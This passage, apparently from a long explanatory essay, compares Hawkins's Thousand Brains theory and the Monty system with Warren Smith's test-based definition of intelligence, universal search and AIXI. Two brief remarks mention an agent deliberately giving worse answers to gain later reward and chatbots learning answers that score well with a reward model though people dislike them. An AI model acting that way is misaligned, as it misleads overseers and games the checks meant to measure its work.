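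Goertzel finds nothing significantly wrong with Hawkins's 2004 account of the brain, but calls it "badly incomplete". A mind could make any number of predictions at a given moment, and Hawkins doesn't explain how it picks the useful ones. Nor does he explain how connections between neurons produce abstract reasoning, beyond attributing it to memory and prediction. The later work on objects made of other objects answers part of this by describing how a column could reuse old models inside new ones, but it doesn't come close to explaining how someone proves a theorem.

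### Monty, a program built from columns

If a machine built on Hawkins's principles worked, that would be some evidence that they are enough for at least some kinds of learning. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and is now a non-profit, aims to build a platform for AI and robotics. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the project's principles as fundamentally different from those of deep learning. The project's first system is called Monty, after Mountcastle.

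Monty has three kinds of parts. Sensor modules turn raw input into a standard message that contains a location, the orientation of the surface there, and details such as colour. Learning modules, modelled on columns, store objects and recognise them. A motor system moves the sensor. Because all the parts exchange the same kind of message, developers can add sensors or learning modules without redesigning the rest.

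To recognise an object, a learning module keeps a large set of hypotheses. Each consists of an object, a rotation *R*, a location *x* on the object, and a score for the evidence so far. When the sensor makes a movement *v*, the module updates the location in every hypothesis that is still in contention:

*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *R*⁻¹*v*

The term *R*⁻¹ converts a movement through the room into a movement across the object, as the mug on its side required. The module then compares what it senses with what it has stored near the new location. The score rises if the surface matches and falls if it doesn't. A matching colour can also raise the score, but a wrong colour cannot lower it, so shape matters most. Monty stops once one hypothesis beats all the others by a set margin, or after 500 steps.

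Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator with 77 household objects. Its sensor covers only a small patch of the surface at a time. During training, Monty scanned each object from 14 angles and was given its name and rotation. Random guessing would give about 1.3% accuracy.

| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
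| Noise in the sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations, and every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last result is notable because Monty had never encountered these objects in a different colour, and many of them are hard for people to tell apart by shape alone. The Atari-playing agents did badly when small details of their games changed, whereas Monty loses accuracy gradually.

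The system can also choose where to look. If the leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it moves the sensor to where the mug's handle should be. Adding this to a rule for following curved edges raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28, so most of the benefit came from the simpler rule. Adding learning modules that vote reduced the number of steps considerably, with about the same accuracy.

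Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, a common kind of image-recognising network. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% of objects correctly, compared with roughly 30% for a transformer trained from scratch. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images named objects as well as Monty did, but was much worse at judging their rotation. When the systems learned the 77 objects one at a time, Monty kept almost everything it had learned, while the transformer overwrote its earlier knowledge. They estimate that training Monty took about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than training the pretrained transformer.

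These comparisons favour Monty in some ways. The computation counted for the pretrained transformer includes training on more than 21,000 categories of image, while the task used only 77 objects. Monty avoids forgetting partly because it stores each new object separately, so recognising something takes more computation as it learns more objects. Leadholm and colleagues reply that earlier work found the same resistance to forgetting in a similar model of fixed size, and that Monty has about 4 million parameters after training, compared with the transformer's 86 million. They also restricted Monty, which could not move around the object in most of these comparisons. They don't argue that it is better than all other learning systems, and they did not test it against methods designed to prevent forgetting.

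Every object in the tests also appeared alone, in simulation, and nothing moved except the sensor. According to *Object Behaviors*, part of the Thousand Brains Project's documentation, the theory so far explains how a system learns static structure and needs extending to cover staplers that open or traffic lights that change colour. The project's video on the system's history, *The Legend of Monty* (2025), includes a robot hackathon, work with ultrasound and models of composite objects. But in August 2026 Hawkins and colleagues wrote that some of their ideas, particularly about learning composite objects, had yet to be tested in a computational model. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) points out that Monty also ignores the order in which it meets features, so a smooth patch, a curve and an edge give the same evidence as the same features in reverse.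 Hawkins's 2004 book had made stored sequences central to how the brain remembers.

Monty shows that columns, reference frames and movement can produce fast and robust learning of shapes, but not that they produce generality. It is still as narrow as a speech recogniser, since it only names household objects and judges their rotation. Its developers hope that the same modules will later learn very different things, including through other senses. Demonstrating that would be much stronger evidence for Hawkins's argument than a higher score on the household objects.

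### Language models and the third premise

Hawkins says that trained systems lack a model of the world, and his usual example is an image classifier, which gives one label to one picture and has no equivalent of eye movements. Leadholm and colleagues add that such networks tend to recognise objects by texture rather than shape. The Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle was a similar shortcut.

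Language models are a much harder case for him, because developers first train them to predict. tianpan.co's *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026), an engineer's reading of the 2004 book, calls Hawkins right about what the brain does and "almost certainly wrong" about how to build a machine that does it. Hawkins holds that a model of the world corrects itself through prediction errors. A network that has corrected itself on an enormous number of predictions about text could therefore also acquire a model of the world, secondhand, from people who did the sensing and moving. For example, Nicolò Fusi of Microsoft Research says a language model has learned that a cup knocked off a table falls, because its training text included a lot about falling cups.

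Ahmad, who has worked with Hawkins since 2005, still sees large differences between language models and the brain. A typical language model has one internal representation from which it produces the next word, whereas the brain has thousands of columns that each build a model. The columns work in parallel, learn all the time and also control movement.

Hawkins has made similar points. The August 2026 paper lists three differences between his theory and deep learning. In his theory, movement enters at every level of processing, the hierarchy records how objects fit together, and learning happens through local changes instead of an error signal that passes back through the whole network. On language models, he says in a Numenta interview quoted in the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote* that he is not against "more limited forms of AI, such as ChatGPT", and Numenta sells technology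 that makes such models cheaper to run. But he expects that people will eventually build machines that are intelligent in the way humans are, and that these will work much as the brain does. According to the description of another interview, Life with Machines' *AI Isn't Intelligent*, he dismisses deep learning as fancy pattern matching.

The best reply to this argument is what language models can now do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes models that carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, and finds little hard evidence that making them bigger will soon stop working. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agree with Hawkins that scale will not be enough. But language models have none of the four attributes, at least in the form that Hawkins describes, and they can already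 do a far wider range of tasks than a speech recogniser or a chess program. Hawkins can respond that their intelligence differs in kind from a human's, which may be true, but that does not mean they cannot become general.

For speech recognisers, image classifiers and game-playing programs, the third premise is mostly right. For language models, "no such model" is too strong. The dispute is over how good a model a system can learn from text, and how much it matters that the model stays fixed after training.

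### Does a machine have to work like a brain?

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the brain has one way to become general and that narrow systems don't use it. To conclude that better applications won't lead to general intelligence, Hawkins also needs the premise that no other way exists, or at least that none is practical. He does believe this, and said in 2019 that nobody would create fully intelligent machines until people understood how the human brain works.

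Goertzel disagrees, although he shares Hawkins's low opinion of narrow AI. He thinks the field concentrates on narrow problems because they give quick results, and that this is a reason to work on general systems now, without waiting for neuroscience. He suspects the brain's algorithms suit the strengths and weaknesses of neurons, and that software will need quite different ones to make good use of a computer. If the connections between neurons turn out to approximate reasoning with probabilities, for example, programmers could write software that reasons with probabilities directly. Goertzel admits that this is intuition, and that neither he nor Hawkins knows how far engineers have to depart from the details of the brain.

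Goertzel's own alternative, Novamente, was unfinished when he wrote the review, so in 2004 neither he nor Hawkins had built a general machine. Since then, the broadest systems have come from training neural networks at large scale, an approach that Hawkins thought missed the point and Goertzel did not propose.

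## Warren Smith's definition of intelligence

Warren D. Smith, a mathematician, defines intelligence by results, regardless of how a machine works inside, whereas Hawkins thinks a general machine will have to work much as the brain does. In an unpublished report, *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (2006), Smith proposes a test that a computer can run without human judges and a way to rank whatever takes it. He describes much of the report as a rediscovery of Marcus Hutter's theory of optimal agents, which he came across when his own ideas were nearly complete.

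### Generality, final competence and efficiency

Smith describes generality as a willingness to investigate any kind of problem and an ability to make progress on some of them. Monkeys use tools, but nobody has seen one investigate what makes stars shine, what fire does to iron ore, or whether White can force a win at chess.

Smith admits that this comparison favours humans, because humans chose the questions. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the American West, hides seeds in thousands of places across 100 square miles and remembers them six months later, even under snow. People have much worse memories. But people will work on the bird's problem if someone asks them to, and he thinks the solutions they eventually find are as good as the bird's or better. He admits that this can take a very long time. Chemists, for instance, still cannot match a bacterium at many kinds of chemical synthesis.

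Willingness is an odd requirement for a machine, and the formal test does not measure it. The tester chooses the problems, so an entity is not penalized for never asking its own questions.

Smith also judges intelligence by final rather than initial competence. A shorter version of the paper, *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)* (2006), points out that human infants are less competent than most newborn animals in almost every way, yet people call humans more intelligent. On this view, a skill that designers build into a machine only raises its initial competence.

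The difficulty is that almost any system can become competent given enough time. Legg and Hutter note that a system could eventually solve a hard problem just by trying a vast number of solutions, which might not take much intelligence. They think intelligence depends more on how quickly a system learns.

Smith's partial answer is that an intelligent entity must not use absurd amounts of time or memory. He directs this mainly at a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who record every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine looks up what the other person has said so far, picks a recorded conversation that starts that way, and types the next line. It would pass for an intelligent person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply.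 Smith objects that the list of conversations would not fit in the universe.

The joke is unfair, because Block did the arithmetic himself. He assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, and that matter might be infinitely divisible, which would leave room to store all the conversations. In a footnote, Smith rejects both replies, arguing that physics limits how much information a region of space can hold and that arguments about other universes prove nothing about intelligence in this one.

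Block asks what the concept of intelligence involves, so an imaginary machine is a fair counterexample, whereas Smith asks what an intelligent machine would be like if someone built one. Nobody could build Block's list, so any real machine that converses well for an hour must produce its replies in some other way. (*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, rejects his conclusion for another reason, arguing that the machine's flaw is in its linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes.) Smith's answer is less useful against smaller lists, such as one of good moves for a single video game, which might well fit in a computer. It also doesn't answer John Searle, whom Smith criticises along with Block. Searle argues that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything, which would be just as worrying if the system were small and fast.

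Legg and Hutter would call Block's machine intelligent if it did well in a wide enough range of situations. They consider a resource limit in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", because unavoidable limits don't need to be mentioned, and if a new kind of computer removed the limits, the resulting powerful machines would still be intelligent.

### How the test works

Smith wanted a replacement for the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. That test gives no numerical score, and an intelligent foreigner who didn't speak the judges' language would fail it. Smith's test replaces the judges with two programs, a problem generator and a solution checker. The entity under test can be a program, a person or anything else. Problems and answers are strings of 0s and 1s.

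Each round goes as follows:

1. The entity signals that it is ready.
2. The generator produces a problem, along with some secret data that only the checker sees, such as a known solution.
3. The entity sends an answer.
4. The checker reads the problem, the secret data and the answer, and returns a score, which is a whole number and never negative.
5. The entity either tries the same problem again or asks for the next one. Only its last answer to each problem counts.

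The entity's result is its cumulative score as a function of time:

Score(*T*) = *S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₖ

Here *S*₁ is the final score on the first problem, *S*₂ is the score on the second, and so on up to the last problem the entity finished before time *T*.

Each possible pair of generator and checker is a separate intelligence test, and there are infinitely many such pairs. An entity with a higher total is more intelligent on that test at that time. Smith calls one entity simply "more intelligent" than another if, in the long run, it does at least as well on every test and better on some. A chess program and a speech recogniser would each do better on some tests, so neither is more intelligent than the other.

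Smith's definition compares scores in the long run, so a slow start does not affect the ranking. Suppose one entity scores 5 points an hour from the start, while another scores nothing for 1,000 hours and then 6 points an hour. The second takes the lead after 6,000 hours, or 250 days, and keeps it, so it is the more intelligent on that test. The ranking would be the same if it had scored nothing for a billion years. Smith uses this property to prove that a universal learner exists, one that eventually matches any efficient competitor on every such test.

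### Scoring a Rubik's cube

One of Smith's examples is a Rubik's cube test. The generator starts with a solved cube, makes *D* random moves, and sends the result as a bitstring. The answer should be a list of moves that solves the cube. A correct solution with *M* moves scores 12*D*/(1 + *M*), rounded up, and any other answer scores zero.

For a cube that is 10 random moves from the start, 12*D* is 120, and the scores are:

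| Answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does not solve the cube | none | 0 |
| Solves it in 500 moves | 120/501 = 0.24 | 1 |
| Solves it in 20 moves | 120/21 = 5.7 | 6 |
| Solves it in 10 moves | 120/11 = 10.9 | 11 |
| Solves it in 8 moves | 120/9 = 13.3 | 14 |

An 8-move answer is possible when some of the random moves cancel out. Any correct answer earns at least one point, however long it is.

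Since the total depends on time, the entity has to decide when an answer is good enough. Suppose it can find a 20-move solution in one minute or a 10-move solution in four. In an hour it can solve 60 cubes at 6 points each, for a total of 360, or 15 cubes at 11 points each, for 165, so the quick method scores higher. Smith notes that a tester can change this by transforming the scores. If the checker cubed every score, the quick method would earn 12,960 points in an hour and the slower one 19,965. A ranking on a test like this therefore depends partly on how the tester rewards speed and quality.

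### Why nobody explains the task

Nobody tells the entity that the bitstrings represent a cube, what a move is, how to write one down, or even that there is a puzzle. It has to work all of this out from problems, answers and scores.

Easy problems let an entity start learning by trial and error. There are 18 ways to turn one face of a Rubik's Cube, so five bits are enough to label a move. When the cube is one move from solved, an entity that tries every string of up to five bits needs at most 62 attempts to score above zero. When the cube needs 10 moves, the answer is 50 bits long and there are about 10¹⁵ strings of that length, so an entity that hadn't learned from easier cubes would have almost no chance of solving it. Smith therefore suggests starting with mostly easy problems, and an informal version of the test also lets the tester supply correct solutions.

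Smith considered describing each problem in words but rejected the idea because it would favour entities that knew the language. It would also leave out the work of finding a good statement of the problem, which he thinks is central to intelligence because it is often a large part of solving problems in real life. As an example of what humans can do without an explanation, he describes the Swedish mathematician Arne Beurling. In June 1940, Beurling took two weeks to work out how an early version of a German cipher machine operated, using only intercepted messages. He had never seen the machine or any of the messages in plain text.

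This design has a drawback. Legg and Hutter point out that when a tester guides an animal or machine by rewards alone, learning what the task is gets mixed up with solving it. A low score on the cube test could mean that the entity is bad at puzzles, or that it didn't realise it had been given one. The test is also a poor measure of how useful a system would be to someone who can explain what they want, as most people do when they use language models.

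### Why the answers must be quick to check

Smith requires the generator and the checker to run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of their input. Computer scientists also classify problems by this standard. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, and in NP if a program can check a proposed answer in polynomial time.

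The abbreviated version gives the example of finding a factor of 9797. Finding one takes some searching, but checking the answer 97 takes a single division, which gives exactly 101. For a number hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer find a factor quickly, but checking one is still easy. Every problem in P is also in NP, and most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

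Smith's test problems are roughly the NP problems, though he defines a more exact class that allows for random numbers in the scoring. He chose them mainly because a tester has to be able to work out the scores and defend them to a sceptic, which he says ordinary IQ tests don't allow. A common type of IQ question asks for the next number in a series such as 1, 3, 7, 13. The answer could be 21, because the numbers fit *n*² − *n* + 1, or 19, because they are every other prime if 1 counts as a prime. Smith also justifies 17, 25 and several other answers, and concludes that such questions measure whether someone thinks like the person who wrote the test.

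If a short program generates the series, the correct answer is whatever that program produces next. Several programs may fit the numbers so far, so Smith prefers the shortest and expects longer series to rule out the others. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a sequence test, calculates how long a series must be to rule out a program that just lists the numbers. For one of its questions, the listing program takes about 106 bits plus 4 bits for each number, and the test can rule it out only when its length exceeds 174 bits, which requires at least 18 numbers. A series of that length might still not rule out more complicated programs.

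Smith also argues that working out the task is itself an NP problem. The generator is a fast program, so an entity can guess the program and check the guess against the problems it has already seen.

Smith argues that NP is enough because a perfect solver of NP problems could do so much. It could find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis under 200 pages long, if there is one, because a computer can check a fully formal proof quickly. It could find a short physical theory that fits a given set of measurements, or the fastest program for a precisely specified job. Such an entity would clearly be intelligent, even if it could do nothing else. But this argument covers only perfect or nearly perfect scorers. It gives much less reason to think that an entity with a middling score is more intelligent than one with a slightly lower score.

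### Tunes, floods and cosmology

Smith worries that the restriction might leave out something important, and lists human projects whose results no program can easily score, including theories of the birth of the universe, flood protection for cities, good tunes and software that understands human language. He considers having the test-takers mark each other's work, but finds this unreliable. If two entities were far better than the rest, for example, the others might not know which of the two was better. If most of them shared the same weakness, they might give each other high marks.

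Smith would instead have someone write down criteria that a computer can check. This works fairly well for cosmology, perhaps better than he claims. He only requires that a theory fit the data available at the time, but his test already allows for secret data. A tester could therefore hold back some observations and score each theory on how well it predicts them, much as developers test a speech recogniser on recordings it hasn't heard.

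Flood protection is harder. A program could check that a plan stays within budget and that its walls hold back a four-metre surge in a simulation. But whoever writes those criteria must first decide how much safety is worth paying for, which districts come first, and whether the simulation should include the pumps losing power. Those decisions are much of the work, and they are made before the solver starts. This is in some tension with Smith's reason for not describing problems in words, which was that finding the right statement of a problem is a large part of solving it.

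Criteria can also miss what people want, as when speech recognisers earned good scores by copying the mistakes in the European Parliament's transcripts.

Smith accepts that only people can judge tunes and human language, and he bans both from the test. He says he doesn't disdain them, but wants a test that is fair to nonhumans and works with no humans around. In a footnote, he adds that a strong enough NP solver, given a large collection of music that people had rated from 1 to 10, could find a formula that predicted the ratings and then write tunes that scored well on it.

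Chatbot developers now do something similar. They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as rewards. This has been very useful, but it needs people to supply the ratings, and the first model can learn to produce answers that score well even though people don't like them.

The restriction loses something important. It is a sensible limit on what a fully automatic test can measure, but Smith builds it into the definition of intelligence, so it needs to be more than a limit on testing. This loss matters more now than it did in 2006, since AI agents tend to do better on tasks where a program can check their work than on open-ended projects.

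### Machines in 2006 and since

Smith thought AI researchers lacked a clear idea of what intelligence is and how to build it, and that hardware was no longer the obstacle. He crudely estimated that a 2005 Intel chip had at least as much raw processing power as a human brain.

Smith lists areas in which computers had equalled or surpassed the best humans:

- solving differential equations exactly
- chess, draughts, backgammon, Scrabble and a few other games
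- searching huge collections of text for key words
- landing and controlling aircraft
- piecing together DNA sequences from fragments
- working out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements
- diagnosing blood infections and meningitis, and recommending treatment

The last of these was MYCIN, the medical program McCarthy had criticised for its brittleness. In chess, a commercial program on a modest computer was rated about 2845, while the top-rated human was rated 2804. In Smith's terms, each program did very well on one or a few tests and would have scored almost nothing on the others.

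Smith saw no hope in the foreseeable future of computers overtaking people at Go or at recognising everyday objects by sight. Both happened within ten years. In 2015 a Microsoft neural network had an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories with five guesses for each photograph. A person who had practised on the test had an error rate of 5.1%. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. The Go result is more clear-cut than the ImageNet one because the network had trained on pictures from the same collection as the test, a weakness shared by the LibriSpeech comparison in speech recognition.

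Smith had made fun of AI's founders for their optimism, and worked out that their successful predictions had taken three to five times as long as they expected. But he was too pessimistic about these two problems. He also called a definition of intelligence a prerequisite for progress in AI, and neither breakthrough needed one. His recommendation of an annual contest with public scores, like the computer chess tournaments, held up better. Image recognition improved rapidly through a yearly contest on ImageNet, though that contest covered a single task and Smith wanted one that covered thousands.

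### Legg and Hutter's criticisms

One of Legg and Hutter's three criticisms of Smith's definition is that he restricts the test problems to P. They accept that this might be practical, but don't see why it belongs in the definition of intelligence. If a breakthrough let agents solve some of the hard problems in NP as well, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

This misreads Smith. He puts the checker in P and the problems in NP, so the agents in their example would simply get higher scores on his tests. The same confusion appears in a companion survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, where Legg and Hutter (2007) say that the problems must be in P. They explain this as meaning that "the solution must be verifiable in polynomial time", which describes NP. Smith may have contributed to the mistake by recommending "restricting to P" near the end of his paper, but there he is talking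 about the programs that solve the problems.

A corrected version of the objection is stronger. Some problems appear to lie outside NP. For example, nobody knows a quick way to check that a chess move is the best one on a board of any size. Smith accepts that solving such problems would take a higher form of intelligence, but he excludes them because a tester could not score the answers efficiently, although it could still compare two chess players by having them play each other. Legg and Hutter are right that a practical limit on testing need not be a limit on intelligence.

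Legg and Hutter also object that Smith's test is static, because nothing the entity does changes the problems it gets. But they describe a dynamic test as one in which the tester sets a series of problems and gives feedback so that the test-taker can adapt, and Smith's test does exactly that. Their real objection is that the environment is passive, and they are right about this. The test measures how well an entity learns, but not how well it chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Legg and Hutter write that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

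Smith deliberately chose a passive test, in which the tester can't react to answers. A tester that could react might reward an entity for winning its first 100 games of chess, then give it zero forever if it won another. He also wanted a "pet AI" that gives the best answers it can, and he feared that an agent trained in a reactive environment might give worse answers on purpose if it predicted that this would bring more reward later. That is a good reason to be careful about which machines to build, but it doesn't show that intelligence excludes acting well.

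Smith's test can cover some kinds of action indirectly. For example, an answer could be a program that steers a robot vacuum cleaner, and the checker could run it in a simulated flat and measure how much floor it cleans. But the test doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, such as a robot knocking a vase off a shelf, because an entity that gives a poor answer loses only time and can always submit another.

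The remaining criticism is that Smith doesn't specify which tests to use. He wants researchers to contribute them to a common pool, which he considers unavoidable because he proved that no single test of his kind can stand in for all the others. He guesses that AI would be close to success if a program did well on 17,000 out of 20,000 tests while being no longer than about 2,000 of the tests combined. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the choice of tests by averaging over all computable environments, but nobody can calculate it exactly, and they mark it as impractical in their own comparison.

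The criticism applies more to the contest than to the definition. Smith's definition covers every possible test, so nobody has to choose which ones to include. But it rarely ranks one real system above another, because most systems are better than the others at some test. A contest would give every system a score, but the score would depend on which tests people had chosen. If half the tests were board games, a program that could only play board games would appear fairly intelligent.

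## A learner that is general in theory, and what it costs to run

Smith's definition rarely ranks one real system above another, but he proves that one kind of program would, in the long run, do at least as well as any efficient competitor on every test. This program, which he calls a "uniformly asymptotically competitive intelligence", is a universal learner that tries out all possible programs and uses whichever has scored best so far.

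### Trying every program

Smith shows that no efficient program can always get the maximum score unless P equals NP. Random problems also make this impossible. Suppose a tester tosses a coin once for the first problem, twice for the second and so on, and gives a point only for predicting every toss in a problem. The maximum score grows without limit as the test goes on. But the chances of success are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so no learner can expect more than one point in total. Smith therefore aims only to match any competitor that could actually exist.

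The learner does four things:

1. It goes through all possible programs in a fixed order, such as shortest first, and adds one to its collection with each new problem.
2. It runs the programs in the collection on the problems so far, and estimates how many points each would have earned for the time it used.
3. It answers the next problem with the program that has the best estimate.
4. It spends half its time answering and the other half searching for something better.

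Suppose each problem is a number and the tester gives a point for doubling it, but the learner doesn't know the scoring rule. One program on the list always answers 0, another repeats the number, and a third doubles it. After the problems 3, 8 and 5, the first two programs have no points and the third has three, so the learner uses the third from then on. In practice, the doubling program would come after a great many others that crash or print nonsense.

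No general method can identify in advance every program that never stops, so Smith considers only programs that first calculate a step limit from the length of their input, then count down and stop at zero. Programmers can write any polynomial-time program this way, so the list still includes every efficient competitor. If a program is slow, the learner runs a little of it during each problem until it finishes. If a program uses random numbers, the learner reruns it with new ones, and its average score approaches the true value.

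According to the theorem, the learner's expected total score on any of Smith's tests is, in the long run, at least as high as that of any particular polynomial-time competitor. The learner uses at most a constant factor more computing time than the competitor, and its memory use grows at most in proportion to time.

The proof uses the fact that the competitor is itself a program, so it is on the list and the learner reaches it after a finite number of problems. From then on, the learner uses either that program or another that has done at least as well. The number of points it lost before then is fixed, so the loss matters less as the totals grow. The learner can never confirm that it has found the best program, so it has to keep searching. If searching takes half its time, its running time doubles, but it can bring this factor arbitrarily close to 1 by gradually reducing the share of time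 it spends searching.

Smith's sketch omits one difficulty. Under his rules, an entity can submit trial answers only to the current problem, and scoring answers to earlier problems may require the tester's secret data. The learner could instead test its programs on each new problem before moving on. That seems to repair the proof, at least for competitors whose answers don't depend on the scores they received earlier.

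### The price of the search

The learner has to find a competing program before it can match it, and each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try. The table is calculated for a machine that can test 10¹⁸ programs a second, which is a generous assumption.

| Length of program | Programs of that length | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about a second |
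| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | two weeks |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 120 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 42 billion years |

The last figure is about three times the age of the universe, and 120 bits is only 15 characters of ordinary text, often less than a single line of computer code.

Smith tries the method on the quadratic formula, which he writes as a tree of 16 symbols. There are about 10¹⁷ formulas of that size, too many for a computer in 2006 to check in a year. The machine in the table could check them in a tenth of a second, but the formulas for cubic and quartic equations are far longer. Smith estimates that a learner of this kind would need between 10⁹⁹⁹ and 10⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ years of computing to surpass people at essentially everything.

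He did find that the computer can save work if the list puts similar programs next to each other, because it can then rerun only the part that has changed since the previous program. For programs without loops, the average work per program then stays the same however long the programs get, although the list is no shorter.

Smith also argues that in the worst case nobody can do much better. His argument comes from code-breaking:

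1. A cipher such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) uses a secret key to scramble a message. With the key filled in, the cipher is a short, fast program.
2. A tester could use this program to set problems, giving a message each time and asking for the scrambled version.
3. A learner that quickly found a program for this test would have broken the cipher.
4. Cryptographers widely believe that there is no way to break a good cipher of this type that is much faster than trying all the keys, and a key of *N* bits has 2ᴺ possibilities.

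So if the cryptographers are right, any general learner will sometimes need exponential time. For a 128-bit key, the machine in the table would need about 11 trillion years.

This is a strong argument about the worst case, though it depends on an unproved belief about ciphers. It is much weaker for ordinary tasks. Cipher designers make sure that a nearly correct key gives a message as garbled as any other wrong key, so a code-breaker can't tell when a guess is close. Developers can measure partial progress on most useful tasks. A slightly better speech recogniser, for example, makes slightly fewer errors, so developers can train one by adjusting its weights a little at a time instead of testing every possible setting.

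### Levin's search and Hutter's AIXI

Leonid Levin described a similar search in a two-page Russian paper in 1973, for problems whose answers are quick to check. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, explains that someone who doesn't know which of two programs will solve a problem faster can run both at half speed and wait at most twice as long as the faster one would take alone. Levin's search extends this to all programs at once, giving a program of length *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. It checks each answer and stops at the first correct one.

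The time needed is therefore roughly:

search time ≈ 2ˡ × (time for the best program to find and check the answer)

The search spends about a millionth of its time on a 20-bit program, so if that program could solve the problem in one second on its own, the search takes about 12 days. If the program is 40 bits long, the search takes about 35,000 years.

The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so in theory the search is as fast as the best program, apart from a constant. Smith points out that if P equals NP, meaning that a fast method exists for every problem whose answers can be checked quickly, then Levin's search is already such a method and nobody needs to discover one. But the constant is enormous. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) attributes the method's limited use in practice to it, and *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that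 nobody can lower the bound in general.

Levin's search starts again with each problem, so this factor slows it down every time. Smith's learner keeps the program it has found, so its search mainly adds one long delay at the start. Marcus Hutter's method in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) makes a similar trade. It also searches through mathematical proofs for programs that are provably correct and provably fast, which almost removes the multiplying factor but adds another delay. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another theorist of universal learning, writes in *The New AI* that either kind of constant, multiplying or added, may make universal search infeasible in practice.

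Hutter's best-known proposal, AIXI, is an agent, so it also has to choose actions. As Legg and Hutter describe it, AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. AIXI then adjusts the weights according to how well each environment fits what has happened so far. For each possible action, it calculates the expected future reward, averaged over all the weighted environments, and takes the action with the highest average.

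Hutter proved that AIXI's performance becomes optimal in any environment where a general agent could achieve this, but no computer can run AIXI, because no program can always find the length of the shortest description. He also defined a version that a computer could run in principle by considering only programs up to a given length *l* and running time *t*. The computation for each action is roughly *t* × 2ˡ, so a length limit of 100 bits again multiplies the computation by about 10³⁰.

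Practical approximations have to restrict the possibilities much more. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published one that covers only environments in which the next observation depends on a limited stretch of recent history, and that samples possible futures instead of evaluating all of them. Without being given the rules, it learned to play noughts and crosses and a very simple form of poker, and made progress at a cut-down version of the video game Pac-Man. The same method worked on all of these games, but they were tiny. The restrictions that made it practical to run also excluded most of the environments that make AIXI general.

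### Why the order of the list matters

A program that can in principle learn anything is easy to write. Smith says that his learner would not be difficult to write out in full in an ordinary programming language. Making a general learner that works in a reasonable time is hard. Legg and Hutter leave the amount of computation out of their definition of intelligence, but they still call getting the most intelligence out of each unit of computation a key goal of AI.

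The length of the search depends largely on the learner's prior, which is what it assumes beforehand. In a search over programs, the prior is the order in which the programs are tried. If a useful program takes 100 bits to describe in one programming language and 30 in another, the search in the second language is 2⁷⁰ times shorter.

Smith's example of adding two binary numbers shows how much a good prior can shrink a learner's search. Suppose the learner already has a template that moves along both numbers one position at a time and stores one bit as it goes. The inputs at each position are a digit from each number and the stored bit. These three bits have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for turning them into one bit. Smith counts only these 256 candidates, but addition needs two rules, one for the digit to write and one for the bit to carry. That makes 256² = 65,536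 pairs, which a computer can test almost instantly. Without the template, the learner would also have to discover loops, positions and memory.

He suggests many other aids of this kind, such as giving the learner a library of standard routines to start with, or having it test small changes to programs that already work fairly well. He also sketches a learner for the Rubik's cube that knows the goal, can turn the faces and can look at the colours. It first searches about 10 million short sequences of turns for those that disturb only a few pieces, then combines these to solve any cube. This takes far less searching than going through the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, although the solutions are longer than they need to be.

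All of these aids contain knowledge that people supply. Knowing about cube faces helps a learner with cubes but not with flood protection, so if designers add enough special knowledge, they are back to building narrow systems. Schmidhuber accepts this kind of limit in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, where he says that universal search can inspire very practical methods that are optimal only within a limited search space. A general learner needs priors that help with many tasks, such as the idea of breaking a problem into parts. People could write these priors by hand, or a system could learn them from large amounts of text, as language models do.

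A learner can have a strong prior without ruling anything out. Smith suggests it could spend 5% of its time on the exhaustive search as a backup. It would keep the theoretical guarantee, and nearly all its useful work would come from the other 95%.

### A guarantee that arrives too late

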